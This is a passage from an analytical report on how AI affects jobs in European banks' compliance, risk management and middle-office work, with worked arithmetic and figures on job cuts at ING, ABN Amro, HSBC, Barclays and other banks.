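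Politicians are also pressing for lighter rules, which would reduce compliance work. Eelco Heinen, then the Dutch finance minister, said in 2025 that the system had "overshot its target" and called on banks to concentrate on high-risk cases. Banks had refused accounts to some businesses that depend on cash and to some people with foreign backgrounds. DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) includes proportionate application of the law among the key issues. If a bank is allowed to ask an ordinary saver three questions instead of fifteen, it saves time immediately without new technology.

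These causes are difficult to separate because each makes the others more useful. Supervisors are more likely to accept fewer periodic reviews if a bank's software can detect important changes between reviews. A bank that has cleared its backlog also has complete, recent files, which are better for training a model. Bankers may still prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, because investors are less likely to be impressed that a bank has finished work its regulator ordered.

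Banks also have reasons to keep compliance staff, however. ABN Amro was fined in July 2026 for superficial work on high-risk customers, the group Heinen wanted banks to concentrate on. Analysts who no longer review ordinary savers may therefore move to these harder files, where a single investigation can take days. The new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority will also take over the supervision of selected institutions from DNB, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *National supervision of banks*. Dutch banks that cut staff because DNB has become more relaxed can't be sure that the new authority will be as relaxed.

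## The middle office and risk management: monitoring, credit decisions and models

While compliance staff look for crime among a bank's customers, staff in the middle office and risk management are more concerned with money the bank itself could lose. AI is well established in parts of risk management, especially in scoring borrowers, but it has achieved much less in the middle office's checks on deals the bank has already made.

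### Confirming, valuing and monitoring a swap

Suppose the swap in the mortgage example covers €50 million of fixed-rate loans for ten years. The dealer agrees in a chat to pay 2.60%, but the other bank records 2.65%, a difference of €25,000 a year. Software compares the two records and shows the mismatch to a middle-office employee, who reads the chat and calls the other bank. Bankers call this step confirmation. Reconciliation similarly compares different records of the same positions. If the dealer's system lists 412 swaps and the accounts list 411, someone has to find the missing one.

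Software also values the swap every evening from that day's interest rates. A bond that last traded in March is harder to value. An employee has to collect quotes or estimate a price from similar bonds, and may have to tell the dealer who holds it that the dealer's own estimate was too high.

Limits work in much the same way. This swap loses a little over €40,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that rates fall. If the dealer is allowed to lose up to €100,000 on such a move, two of these swaps fit within the limit and a third does not. A computer can check that instantly. Finding out why the dealer exceeded the limit takes longer, because he may have booked one swap twice, have permission to exceed it for a few days, or be hiding a loss.

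Most of these exceptions resemble the unmatched payments in the back office, and AI could take over many of them. Generative AI can find the agreed rate in the chat and draft the message to the other bank. Older machine learning can suggest that 40 mismatches have the same cause. Exceptions that arise because a dealer is hiding something are harder to hand over to AI, since he will have a plausible explanation ready. In 2008 Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on positions a trader had concealed, after control staff had queried some of his trades and accepted his explanations.

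There is little evidence yet of what AI has done to this work at any named European lender. ING Bank's *Annual Report 2025* lists contact centres, KYC, personalised marketing, wholesale lending and software engineering as its five priority areas for AI. In wholesale banking, the bank put front-office productivity first, although it also uses machine learning to manage liquidity, the cash it needs to meet its payments. Wholesale lending deals rose 50% per employee executing them, which is the nearest thing to a middle-office result, but ING presents this as a benefit of its service hubs.

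Evident Insights' *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which tracks large banks around the world, reports that specialist firms are selling AI tools for credit and for treasury, the department that manages a bank's own cash and funding. Nearly a third of the AI uses that banks reported in the first quarter of 2026 were agents, up from 15% a quarter earlier. But most of the agents were in product and service operations, and a count of uses doesn't show how many people a bank still needs. The prediction that middle-office monitoring jobs will go, which The Next Web attributes to the analysts, is therefore based mostly on the kind of work those jobs involve.

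### A €10,000 loan for a kitchen

Banks have been automating credit decisions for much longer. If one of the couple applies online for a €10,000 consumer loan to replace the kitchen, the bank doesn't have to value a flat, so its decision depends mainly on how likely she is to default.

Lenders have used statistics to estimate this for more than half a century. Slides on ING's instant lending, on the website of the economists' network CEPR (2023), list the data such a model can use. It starts with the transactions on her current account, which software sorts into categories such as salary and rent. It can also use her credit card and overdraft use, her record on other loans, data from a credit bureau, and socio-demographic information. If she banks elsewhere, EU payments law lets her share her transactions with the new lender.

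The traditional model is a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight estimated from thousands of past loans and adds the weights up. In an example with invented numbers, every applicant starts at −3.5, a regular salary subtracts 0.6, and frequent overdrafts add 1.1. An applicant with both has a total of −3.0, which the formula 1/(1 + e³) converts to a default probability of 4.7%.

The bank then needs cut-offs. If it earns €600 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €6,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even at a default probability of about 9%, so it refuses anyone above that. It accepts anyone below 4%. It refers applications between the two to a credit officer, because the expected profit is thin and the model may have missed something. The applicant's probability is 4.7%, so her application goes to an officer. The officer notices that her overdrafts never last more than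 two days and always come just before payday, and approves the loan.

A better model might have detected this too. Models built from decision trees apply a series of tests, and can treat an overdraft differently depending on when the salary arrives. If such a model puts her at 3%, she is approved immediately and the officer never sees her file. Other applicants move from the middle band to a clear rejection. Fewer applicants then fall into the referred band, although the cut-offs are the same.

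Suppose that of 1,000 applications the bank accepts 550, refuses 150 and refers 300. At half an hour each, the referrals take 150 hours. If a better model reduces the number of referrals to 180, they take 90 hours, or somewhat more if the remaining cases are the harder ones.

But a bank can also narrow the band without a better model, by accepting more people automatically. Suppose it stops reviewing 120 of the 300 referred applicants and lends to all of them. The officers would have refused 30 of these, three of whom default. The bank loses €18,000 on the three, earns €16,200 on the other 27, and saves 60 hours of work worth perhaps €3,000. It ends up €1,200 better off, and three more customers are in default. If the loans were five times as large, the same change would leave the bank €6,000 worse off.

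This is one reason automation has gone furthest in small loans. Regulators have accommodated it to some extent. When the EBA consulted on its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), respondents objected that parts of the draft suited only large companies. The EBA then amended its text on automatic models, such as scorecards, for small loans.

### Instant decisions at ING and scoring at other banks

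Credit decisions are the part of risk management where AI has the longest record, and ING uses it there at scale. The bank makes 65% of its credit decisions on Dutch consumer loans instantly, according to its March 2026 slides, and it intends to extend this to other countries. According to its annual report, AI assesses the applicants and processes the applications automatically.

Employees don't necessarily decide the other 35% of applications, since some of those applicants may only have to send a payslip. The 65% figure also has no starting point for comparison, so it doesn't show how much work ING has saved or when. But it suggests how much more work could be cut. If the share rose to 80%, the remainder would shrink from 35% to 20%, a fall of more than two-fifths. Mortgages are far behind, since most of ING's Dutch mortgage applications still fall outside its standard criteria.

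The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the first ten were about 67% of all large banks that reported using AI for credit scoring in production, and the second ten were about 26% of those that reported using it for fraud detection. This implies that, of the roughly 110 banks the ECB supervises directly, only about 15 used AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. By contrast, the ECB reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of large banks used AI in some form.

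Fifteen seems low for a technique so suited to banking, and the definition of AI probably explains much of it. It was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under EU law, according to *AI's impact on banking*, an article by Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) for the ECB's supervision newsletter. A bank with a fully automatic traditional scorecard might therefore report no AI in credit scoring, even though its credit officers would have stopped handling routine cases years ago.

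In the workshops, banks said that people generally made credit decisions with support from AI, although decisions on small retail loans were often automated. The banks stressed that they kept a "human in the loop", but they meant different things by it. At some banks, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked, and had no part in making it.

**Fraud detection** is closer to the alert work in compliance, but the software has to act before the money is gone. A model might stop a €3,000 transfer that a pensioner makes at 2 a.m. to an account she has never paid before, and an investigator then calls her. The banks reported greater accuracy, smaller losses and fewer false alarms. Singh and colleagues add that this reduces the need for manual reviews. Banks could therefore need fewer investigators, provided that fraud attempts don't grow faster than the models improve.

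The ECB's findings are self-reported by the banks, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. They also found that banks had trouble putting a financial value on the benefits, so banks would probably also have trouble estimating how many jobs their models cut.

The table sets out how far AI has come in each kind of work.

| Work | Where | Kind of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
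| Consumer-loan decisions | ING, Netherlands | Automated scoring | At scale |
| Mortgage scoring | ING, Australia | Machine-learning scorecards | In use |
| Mortgage cases that need a person | ING, Netherlands | AI agent | Wider roll-out planned after a pilot |
| Credit proposals for companies | ABN Amro | Generative AI | In use, extent unclear |
| Credit scoring | 10 of the 13 workshop banks | Mainly decision trees | In use |
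| Fraud detection | 10 of the 13 workshop banks | Decision trees and neural networks | In use |
| Liquidity management | ING, wholesale banking | Machine learning | In use, extent unclear |

### What generative AI adds

None of the 13 banks used generative AI to score borrowers or detect fraud in the summer of 2025. They cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. The models have improved greatly since then, but some of the difficulty has little to do with their capability. A bank tests a scoring model on old loans whose outcomes it knows. If it asks a language model to rate a company as of 2019, the model's training data may include the company's bankruptcy in 2021, and the test would then greatly overstate how well the model predicts defaults.

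Generative AI is more useful for the reading and writing around a decision. When a company wants to borrow €20 million, an analyst writes a credit memo that describes the business, reviews several years of accounts, sets out the risks and recommends whether to lend. A committee or a senior credit officer then decides. ABN Amro's assistant Lenny already drafts these memos. If an analyst spends 40% of her time on memos and AI halves that time, the bank gains a fifth of her week. The bank might then employ fewer analysts, or review each borrower twice a year instead of once.

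ING's mortgage agent does similar work on applications that its rules can't settle. DutchNews' *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check mortgage applications* (2026) reports that some 50 mortgage specialists were using it by June and that ING planned to roll it out after a successful trial. If the 10% to 15% productivity gain reported for Dutch mortgages applied to all 50, it would save the work of about five or six people. ING says its staff make faster decisions with fewer errors and have more time for complex cases.

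Van Stiphout, ING's chief operating officer, described a bigger change to Computer Weekly, in which mortgage customers would no longer need to speak to a person because a digital agent would collect their data and do the credit checks. That would affect advisers at least as much as credit officers, so some of the job losses would be in the front office.

### Building the models and checking them

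**Model validation** means checking a scoring model that someone else built. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers, or about 100, will default within a year, and the validator finds that 160 did. Chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 20, so the cause is probably a recession, a change in the kind of customer, or a fault in the model. The validator also checks the data, tests the model on loans its builders did not use, and writes a long report.

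Validation is skilled work, but it consists largely of code, statistics and documents, all of which AI now handles well. An agent could rerun the tests overnight and draft the report by morning. Few banks in the 2025 workshops had automated validation tools for fraud models, so much of that work was still left to automate.

The cost of a mistake is the better argument for caution, and it would give a bank good reason to keep checking its models carefully even if no law required it. A clerk who misreads a payslip causes one bad loan, whereas a model could underestimate defaults by one percentage point across €5 billion of loans. If the bank loses 60% of each loan that defaults, that error costs €30 million, enough to pay 300 validators €100,000 each for a year.

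Validation also needs some independence from development. If developers and validators rely on the same AI system, it may overlook the same flaw twice. A bank can use different systems or have people design the tests, but either choice reduces the saving.

Some current practices also create steady work. None of the 13 banks let its models keep learning after deployment, so each change to a model means a new version for someone to test. Banks also tended to run new AI models alongside the old ones, at least at first, and while they do, validators have two models to look after instead of one.

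Risk reporting may be easier to shrink. Supervisors want regular figures on a bank's capital, largest loans and liquidity, and employees spend much of their time tracing numbers through different systems. AI can find mismatches and draft the commentary. But the data has to be in order first, and the ECB found that only a few banks effectively applied their data standards to AI models. Until the others do, part of the work will move from compiling the report to cleaning the data.

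### The duty to keep independent control functions

EU law limits how far a bank can shrink these departments. Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on how banks govern themselves, requires a risk management function that is independent of the business and has enough authority and resources. Bankers speak of three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk, the second is risk management and compliance, and the third is internal audit. Because the second line must be independent of the first, a lending division can't save money by approving its own scoring model.

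However, the directive sets no minimum number of staff. A bank that halves its validation team can argue that better software gives the remaining people the resources they need, and the supervisor has to judge whether that is true. The duty of independence almost completely protects the validator's job at a small bank with one developer and one validator, but it leaves room for deep cuts at a large bank with 200 validators.

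Supervisors have more detailed rules for the models that determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) a bank needs. Many large banks calculate this amount from their own estimates of default, under the internal ratings-based approach. They need permission to do this, and must validate the models regularly and complement them with human judgement. In its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, the ECB expects machine-learning models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. These rules slow the replacement of old models and leave validators with a lot to document.

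For now, supervisors seem to want more from the control functions. Singh and colleagues write that banks are working to make sure the second and third lines oversee AI adequately, and that this oversight may need further development. A bank that cut those teams sharply in 2026 would have to justify the cuts to supervisors. By 2030, with better tools and a few more years of experience, supervisors may be more willing to accept such cuts.

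### The SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation, people generally have the right not to be subject to a significant decision that a computer makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case involving a person who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court disagreed, ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

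Without the ruling, the agency could have said that the bank made the decision, even when a bank employee did little more than pass on the score. But the ruling did not ban automated lending. According to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), such scoring is generally not permitted unless an exception applies, and the German court had to examine whether national law provided one. The regulation itself allows, for example, automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, as long as the customer can ask for a person to intervene.

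The EU's consumer credit directive, reproduced on the website Lawplayer, gives borrowers a similar right. If a lender checks a borrower's creditworthiness automatically, the borrower can request human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment.

These rights probably preserve few jobs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications for small loans a year and refuses 15,000. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a person to review their case and each review takes 20 minutes, the bank needs 250 hours of work, about a seventh of one FTE. Even if an employee spent ten minutes on every refusal, that would take about one and a half FTEs. The legal risk may still make a bank cautious about automating larger loans, where a wrong refusal does more harm and the customer is more likely to challenge it.

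### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act treats a system that evaluates an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk. That covers a couple's mortgage or a loan for a new kitchen, but not a loan to a large company. A high-risk system needs documentation, records of its operation, good data and people able to oversee it. According to the law firm William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*, draft guidelines from the European Commission confirm that scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are included, whether the lender built or bought them.

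When the ECB held its workshops, banks were preparing for these rules to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules for creditworthiness systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, gives the same date in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Systems already in use before December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives banks a reason to launch a new scoring model before that date and then leave it largely alone. That won't work for ever, because borrowers change and models go out of date. If re-estimating the weights of an old scorecard counts as a significant design change, most of the exemption could disappear within a few years.

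The amount of work the Act creates also depends on which techniques count as high-risk. The ECB has proposed that traditional ones such as logistic regression generally should not, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. If this were adopted, a bank could avoid the extra duties by keeping its old scorecard, and would have less reason to adopt the decision trees that might narrow its refer band.

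The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft guidelines typically leave out AI that calculates capital requirements for loans to individuals, unless the bank also uses it to assess those people's creditworthiness. This condition matters because EU capital rules require internal ratings to play an essential part in approving credit. A bank can build separate systems for the two purposes, but they will often share data and methods, and lawyers may have to decide which parts belong to which system.

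The Act makes an exception for fraud detection, and most of the banks in the workshops expected their fraud models to fall outside the high-risk class. The Act therefore gives fraud investigators less protection than it gives credit officers. Even for credit decisions, it requires people to oversee the system but not to decide every loan.

### Whether AI creates new jobs in risk management

Banks need staff to do the extra testing and documentation. The Next Web reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts expect banks to add data engineers, people who run AI platforms, and model-risk specialists, while traditional compliance officers and back-office processors leave. This is plausible, but the article includes no estimate of how many people banks will hire, and hiring specialists in Frankfurt would do little for a clerk who loses a job in Leeuwarden.

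So far, banks have mostly reported new structures, which are weaker evidence than hiring figures because a committee can consist entirely of existing staff. About half of the workshop banks had introduced special policies or committees for AI. ING set up a central AI Risk Committee in 2025 to oversee emerging risks in areas such as voicebots and agents. Some banks had appointed a chief AI officer, but the ECB also recorded the practice of giving that title to the existing chief data officer. Nine of the 13 banks had placed AI risk fully within their existing risk management function, and only one had a separate unit for it.

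ING's figures allow a rough estimate of how many jobs the checking might create. According to its slides, the bank has more than 100 AI initiatives and puts over 90% of its AI pilots into production. If each of 100 initiatives needed 30 working days of independent checks a year, the total would be 3,000 days, the work of about 14 FTEs. The 30 days are a guess, and agents may need far more, because an agent that chooses its own steps can go wrong in more ways than a scorecard with 20 inputs. But even ten times as much checking would take only about 140 FTEs, while ING expected its operations staff to shrink by 1,250 FTEs in 2026 alone.

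## How saved working time becomes fewer jobs

Morgan Stanley's analysts expect AI to raise productivity at European banks by about 30% but jobs to fall by only 10% to 20%. Some of the gap is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how banks use the time they save and how easily they can cut staff. Morgan Stanley has not published its calculation, so this section uses reconstructions from press figures and some invented examples.

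### From a 30% gain to a 10% cut

Suppose 1,000 employees each handle 100 files a year. If each could handle 130, the bank would need only about 770 people for the same 100,000 files, so a 30% rise in output per worker allows a 23% cut in jobs. To cut 30% of jobs, the bank would need each file to take 30% less labour, which would raise output per worker by 43%. People use "a 30% efficiency gain" for both a 30% rise in output per worker and a 30% fall in labour per file, and it is not certain which the banks meant when they quoted the figure to Morgan Stanley.

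The possible job cuts also depend on how many employees the gain applies to. Outlook Business, following a Bloomberg report, describes a 30% gain in "banking operations", which could mean the whole bank or only its processing departments. The table shows the largest job cut a bank could make without doing less work.

| Share of staff whose work speeds up | If output per worker rises 30% | If each task takes 30% less labour |
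|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8% | 10% |
| One-half | 12% | 15% |
| 62% | 14% | 19% |
| Everyone | 23% | 30% |

The top right figure matches the first forecast. If a third of a bank's staff work in central services, AI saves 30% of their working time, and the bank converts all of that saving into job cuts, its total workforce falls by 10%. The analysts may have reached their number this way, but the match could be a coincidence.

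A 20% cut is much harder to reach. About 87% of all staff, including many advisers and branch employees, would need to achieve a full 30% gain in output, and the bank could use none of the saved time for other work. The Next Web similarly objects that banks have not yet shown at scale that they can turn productivity gains into job cuts at the rate the May forecast assumes.

Saved hours are also spread across employees, so they don't always add up to whole jobs. If AI saves each of ten clerks in one office 30% of the week, the bank can run the office with seven. If it saves the same share for two clerks in a small office, 1.4 jobs' worth of work remains, and the bank keeps both clerks unless it can merge the office with another. Some forecasts seem to leave this out. According to City AM's *European banking jobs face AI reset ‘not mass job losses’*, the research firm Juniper expected British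 banks to save 178 million working hours over five years, putting 27,000 jobs at risk. Spread evenly over the five years, those hours are the work of about 22,000 full-time employees. If the savings grew over time, the figure for the last year would be higher, so Juniper appears to have counted nearly all the saved time as jobs at risk.

Morgan Stanley's lower estimate of the savings, 4% of costs, is also hard to explain, because cutting 10% of staff on average pay would save 6.1%. Lower pay among the leavers could account for the whole gap only if they earned about two-thirds of the average. That is possible for clerks, but the analysts expect many of the leavers to be over 50, and long service usually brings higher pay. If the leavers earned 10% more than average, cutting their jobs would save 6.7% of costs, and the bank would have to spend two-fifths of that on software, new specialists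 and other items for the net saving to be 4%.

### Where the saved time can go instead

A growing bank can use a productivity gain to avoid hiring. If output per worker rises by 30% over five years, a bank whose work doesn't grow can cut 23% of the staff who do it. If the work grows by 2% a year, the bank can cut 15%. At 4% a year it can cut about 6%, and at 5.4% it can't cut anyone. ING lists "absorbing more volume growth with stable resources" among the benefits of straight-through processing. In 2025 it had 6% fewer operations staff per customer, and 9% fewer relative to customer balances. If both customers and balances grew, the number of operations staff fell by less than either figure.

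New rules can also use up the saved time. If AI cuts the work on a file from an hour to 46 minutes, but a new law adds a five-minute check, the possible job cut falls from 23% to 15%. The EU's new anti-money-laundering rules and most of the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin in the second half of 2027, well before the forecast's end date.

Banks can also use saved working time to improve service. Suppose a mortgage team receives 100 applications on an average day, but 80 on a quiet one and 120 on a busy one. The bank needs enough staff for 100 if customers will wait a few days, but enough for 120 if it promises everyone an answer the same day, and some employees will then have little to do on quiet days. That promise would use up most of a 30% productivity gain, leaving room to cut about 8% of the team. A bank that fully automates the work avoids this problem, which may be one reason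 ING wants instant mortgages and not just fast ones.

Banks also spend savings on other things. ING expected to save about €350 million in 2026, or 3% of its expenses, but it also planned new investments worth 2% of expenses, and inflation was adding 4%. This would leave expenses about 3% higher, before regulatory costs and one-off items. A shareholder looking only at total costs might conclude that the efficiency programme had failed.

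Some of that money pays for new employees. In 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence expected headcount at Europe's top banks to rise by 4% on average, City AM reports, because banks would hire more engineers and data scientists than they lost in vulnerable middle-office jobs. Tomasz Noetzel, who had forecast cuts a year earlier, wrote that the banks' staff faced "AI realignment, not mass job losses, for now". His forecast and Morgan Stanley's can't both be true of 2030, but both could turn out right if banks hire first and cut jobs later.

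Standard Chartered's history shows how many jobs a bank can replace. In November 2026 its chief executive, Bill Winters, told a conference in Hong Kong that the bank had automated away about 25,000 jobs in his 11 years there, but had created others and still had about 100,000 staff. IT之家's *渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the remarks. The staff figure is hard to reconcile with the bank's accounts, which list about 82,000 employees, so Winters may have included contractors or rounded up.

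Still, Winters's figure of 25,000 jobs automated in 11 years works out to about 2,300 a year. The bank's current plan would remove at least 7,800 jobs by 2030, or about 1,700 a year. If his figure is roughly right, the bank has been automating jobs faster than the plan requires for a decade. Under the plan, it would leave more of those jobs unreplaced than before.

### Retirement, resignations and hiring

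The cheapest way for a bank to cut staff is usually to wait for people to leave. Morgan Stanley's analysts called this an "execution-free cost opportunity", according to eFinancialCareers. They found that 27% of European bank staff are over 50 and only 15% are under 30. Nearly a fifth of staff at French banks are over 55. At some Italian banks, such as Banco BPM, 60% are 50 or older.

If the 27% of staff over 50 are spread evenly between 50 and 65 and retire at 65, a third of them will retire within five years. That is about 9% of all staff, or 190,000 people at the 35 banks, close to the 212,000 in the first forecast. If the banks replaced none of them, retirement alone could produce most of a 10% cut. A 20% cut from this group alone would require about three-quarters of them to leave within five years, many well before retirement age.

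Younger people leave too. If 5% of a bank's staff leave each year for any reason and the bank replaces none of them, it shrinks by 23% in five years. To shrink by 10% over the same period, it can replace nearly three in five leavers, but to shrink by 20% it can replace only about one in eight. The bank can therefore reach even the top of the May range through attrition, without compulsory redundancies, but it would have to stop almost all hiring from outside.

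The employees who leave may not be the ones whose work AI has taken over. AI might save the work of four clerks in a payments team of 20. If those clerks are in their thirties, the next employee to retire may be a branch adviser instead. The bank can train one of the clerks to be an adviser, keep a clerk it doesn't need, or pay one to leave. Severance is quick but expensive. A package worth two years' salary takes two years to pay for itself, before taxes and other costs. EMARKETER notes that HSBC was spending heavily on restructuring, including severance pay.

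Hiring few young people causes problems later. Conor Hillery, JPMorgan's co-chief executive for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, warned in the Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times that staff must not lose "an understanding of the basics and fundamentals". He said the bank was using AI to speed up basic work while still training juniors to build cash-flow models and work out price-to-earnings ratios. "Otherwise, we're storing up a big problem for the future," he said.

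Hillery's argument about investment bankers applies at least as well to central services. A clerk learns to settle difficult claims on a flat by first handling hundreds of easy ones. If AI handles the easy ones and the experienced clerks retire, the bank may have nobody who can recognise a wrong answer. The problem would be smaller if AI soon handled the difficult claims too, but a bank can't be sure of that when it decides whether to hire trainees.

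Retirement can also be the reason for using AI. Deutsche Bank will lose tens of thousands of employees to retirement in the coming years, and its chief executive, Christian Sewing, sees AI as the key to coping with this, according to the German article *Das ist die neue Strategie* (2026). When a bank adopts AI because it expects to be short of staff, its headcount still falls, but because it hires fewer people, not because it dismisses employees.

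### Works councils and collective agreements

In much of Europe, a bank has to negotiate before it can make large job cuts. German employees can elect a works council, and the employer must negotiate with it over how to make the cuts and over a social plan that sets severance pay and other help. The council can't forbid the cuts, but if the two sides can't agree on the social plan, a conciliation board decides. German employers must also consider age, length of service, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. This tends to protect older and more expensive staff, which gives banks there another reason to prefer voluntary departures.

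A Dutch works council has the right to advise on such decisions. If the bank goes against the advice, it must wait a month, during which the council can go to court. Collective agreements with unions can add retraining, longer notice or a promise of no compulsory redundancies before a certain date. The union Verdi has asked for commitments at Commerzbank that last beyond 2030, according to *Commerzbank-Übernahme* (2026), a German news report. A promise that ended in 2030 would cover the forecast's whole period but would not protect staff afterwards, when the tools would be much better.

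These limits slow dismissals far more than they slow attrition. A bank that has promised not to dismiss anyone can usually still leave a retiring clerk's post empty. Works councils and unions may therefore have less effect on how many people the bank employs in 2030 than on who leaves, when they leave, and how much they are paid to go.

How quickly banks cut jobs seems to differ between countries. In Britain, where works councils are rare, an employer that plans 100 or more redundancies at one establishment must begin consulting at least 45 days before the first dismissal. Barclays announced its cuts on 22 October 2026 and expected to finish them by the end of the year, while the Dutch bank ABN Amro allowed three years for its own.

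### Plans and results at seven banks

Press lists of AI job cuts often mix cuts a bank has announced, cuts journalists have heard it is considering, and cuts already made. The table lists these separately.

| Bank | Announced | Reported, not announced | Gone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABN Amro | 5,200 FTEs by 2028, compared with 2024 | | About 2,400 FTEs |
| Standard Chartered | Over 15% of corporate function roles by 2030, at least 7,800 | | About 600 in support services in the first half of 2026, without transfers |
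| HSBC | No job target | About 20,000 | 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026 |
| Intesa Sanpaolo | 12,400 by 2029 | | |
| Commerzbank | 7,000, announced by its buyer, UniCredit | | |
| Barclays | About 5,000 in 2026 | | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| NatWest | | | 1,400 in the first nine months of 2026 |

ABN Amro has the best-documented plan, a reduction of 5,200 FTEs by the end of 2028. When it presented the plan in November 2025, the bank expected about half of the reduction to come from attrition. More than 1,000 FTEs had already gone, because the bank counts from 2024. The reduction reached about 1,500 FTEs by the end of 2025 and about 46% of the target, or about 2,400, by the third quarter of 2026. The pace in those nine months was about 100 a month, down from 125 in 2025. ABN Amro acknowledged the slower pace and said it was still on track. That seems right, since it needs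 to lose about 104 a month until the end of 2028.

When Standard Chartered announced its job cuts, it also set a target of raising income per employee by around 20% by 2028. AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage* also gives the bank's target for income growth of 5% to 7% a year from 2025, or 16% to 23% over three years. At 6% a year, the bank would reach its productivity target with less than 1% fewer staff, and at 7% it could add staff. It would still have to cut jobs in corporate functions to meet its target there, but it could meet both targets by moving people to its businesses or hiring in them.

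The press has overstated HSBC's plans more often than any other bank's. Bloomberg reported that HSBC was considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, and eFinancialCareers presented this as a commitment. EMARKETER found no public target for headcount, only a plan to cut employee costs by 8%. HSBC's workforce is still shrinking. *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10% 集團回應* (星島頭條, 2026), a report from Hong Kong, shows that it fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026, or 2.4% of the initial 211,000, with 2,559 of those jobs lost in the last six months. In Britain, the fall over the 18 months was 10%.

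At that pace HSBC loses about 3,400 people a year. If it did cut 20,000 over five years, the rate would be only slightly faster, at 4,000 a year. Such a programme would mostly continue the reorganisation that the chief executive, Georges Elhedery, began when he took over in 2024, even though it sounds like a drastic response to AI.

Intesa Sanpaolo expects its 12,400 departures to save about €570 million a year, according to Lipana and Lozano. That is about €46,000 per person, which seems low for long-serving bank staff once pension and social security contributions are included. The bank may have subtracted new recruits' pay. Lipana and Lozano link AI at Intesa to revenue growth and don't say it caused the departures.

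The largest figure for job cuts at Commerzbank now comes from its takeover by UniCredit, which the European Commission approved without conditions on 16 November 2026. Poelchau (2026) writes in *Commerzbank-Übernahme durch Unicredit*, a comment piece in the German newspaper taz, that UniCredit has announced 7,000 job cuts at the bank. Ten days after the approval, Commerzbank, which was heading for the best year in its history, told its staff that nothing would change immediately in their daily work, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Übernahmekampf*.

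Barclays expects the fastest cuts. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) puts the 5,000 jobs at about 5% of the bank's staff worldwide. Norman's *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (2026) reports that about 1,000 had gone by the end of June. The other 4,000 were due to follow in the second half of the year. Barclays places 60% of the cuts, or about 3,000 jobs, in support functions, including software developers.

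NatWest announced its cuts only after making them. Its staff count fell by 1,000 in the third quarter and by 1,400 over nine months. About a quarter of the cuts came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy, and the people who moved to the buyer still have jobs. NatWest did not count the staff it gained by taking over the wealth manager Evelyn Partners. Excluding an acquisition is reasonable when measuring efficiency, but excluding the sale as well would be more consistent.

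ABN Amro, Barclays, HSBC and Standard Chartered began 2026 with about 415,000 staff. If Barclays completes its plan, the four will have lost about 8,700 of them, or 2.1%, on the figures so far: 5,000 at Barclays, 2,559 at HSBC, about 900 at ABN Amro and 219 at Standard Chartered, whose businesses grew while its support services shrank. For a rough comparison with the first forecast, a steady 10% cut over five years also requires about 2.1% a year. HSBC's and Standard Chartered's figures stop in June, so the full-year fall is probably larger.

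The cuts at these four banks give some support to a 10% forecast, but the banks made news because they were shrinking, and Barclays accounts for more than half of the total. It is also unclear whether AI caused any of the cuts. British lenders cut their staff by 5.25% in a single earlier year, according to figures from The Banker reported in City AM. That is about half the cut Morgan Stanley forecasts over five years.

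### Retired systems, sold businesses and mergers

ABN Amro says it needs fewer people because it is phasing out old computer systems, digitalising whole processes, reducing its number of legal entities and adding AI. A subsidiary with its own banking or lending licence typically needs its own accounts, its own reports to supervisors, and people responsible for its risks and compliance. In 2026 the bank completed the legal merger of its mortgage subsidiary, ABN Amro Hypotheken Groep, a change that can remove central-services work without any AI.

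An old system can create jobs in a similar way. If two systems hold records of the same loans, someone has to compare them and correct the differences. Retiring one system eliminates that work, whereas an AI tool that helps with the comparison removes only part of it. But AI may also help programmers retire the system sooner, in which case some of the reduction in work could fairly be attributed to AI.

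Selling businesses and outsourcing work also make job losses harder to count. ABN Amro agreed in November 2025 to sell Alfam, its personal-loan business, to Rabobank. Any Alfam employees who transfer will move from ABN Amro's headcount to Rabobank's. ABN Amro has also extended its partnership with Infosys, an Indian technology company, to modernise its systems. If Infosys staff take over work that bank employees used to do, the bank has fewer employees, but people are still employed to do that work.

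When banks merge as well as adopt AI, AI's share of some job cuts has no single correct value. Suppose two banks each have 100 people checking payments. After merging, they could manage with 150, and AI could then cut a fifth of those, leaving 120. Counted in this order, the merger removed 50 jobs and AI removed 30. If the banks had introduced AI first, it would have removed 40 of the original 200 jobs, and the merger another 40. AI's share of the 80 lost jobs is therefore either three-eighths or a half, depending only on which came first. Commerzbank's new owner could face this problem, because Commerzbank already expected large savings from AI.

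### Work moved to ING's hubs

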